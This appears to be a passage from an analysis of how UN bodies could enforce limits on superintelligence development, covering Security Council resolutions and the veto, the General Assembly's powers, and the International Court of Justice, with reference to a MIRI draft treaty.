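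The Security Council can even set general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to cap AI training runs. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the duty to obey that resolution would prevail over conflicting treaties, including trade agreements.

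### The veto

A resolution of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The two countries most likely to build superintelligence first can therefore block any action against themselves. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

A permanent member can also use its veto to protect friendly states. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If B were a middle-sized state with a permanent member as its patron, it might be as safe from Council action as the patron.

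A pact between the United States and China would remove much of this obstacle, since the two could jointly propose a Security Council resolution authorizing a strike on a third state. If Russia, Britain and France did not veto it, the strike would be lawful without Article XII. Article XII would let the two act faster and bypass the other three vetoes, but it could not replace the legal authorization that a veto had blocked. Neither the Security Council nor the draft's own Executive Council could restrain the United States or China against its will.

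### The General Assembly and the Court

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly can't order a state to stop training an AI model. It can debate the project, condemn it and recommend sanctions. Since 2022 it has also met automatically to discuss each veto cast in the Security Council.

In its 1950 *Uniting for Peace* resolution, the General Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. The resolution lets the Assembly recommend armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A threat to the peace is not enough, so the resolution would not cover force against an AI project that had harmed nobody. The usual view is also that an Assembly recommendation can't legalise force that the Charter forbids.

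The Assembly could also convene negotiations on a treaty, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. The negotiating conference adopted that treaty by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. China has not accepted it in general, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance during Nicaragua's case against it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could go ahead, and the Court dismissed those in 2016 because it found no legal dispute between the parties. Even a state that wins may get nothing, because enforcement is left to the Security Council.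 In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment.

The parties could write the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction into a new AI treaty, but the MIRI draft leaves disputes to the Executive Council. An advisory opinion is more realistic, since the UN General Assembly can request one without the consent of the leading AI powers. In July 2025 the Court advised that states have a customary duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. The Assembly could ask whether a similar duty applies to AI that its developers may be unable to control. If the Court found that it does, other states would have a legal basis for demanding precautions.
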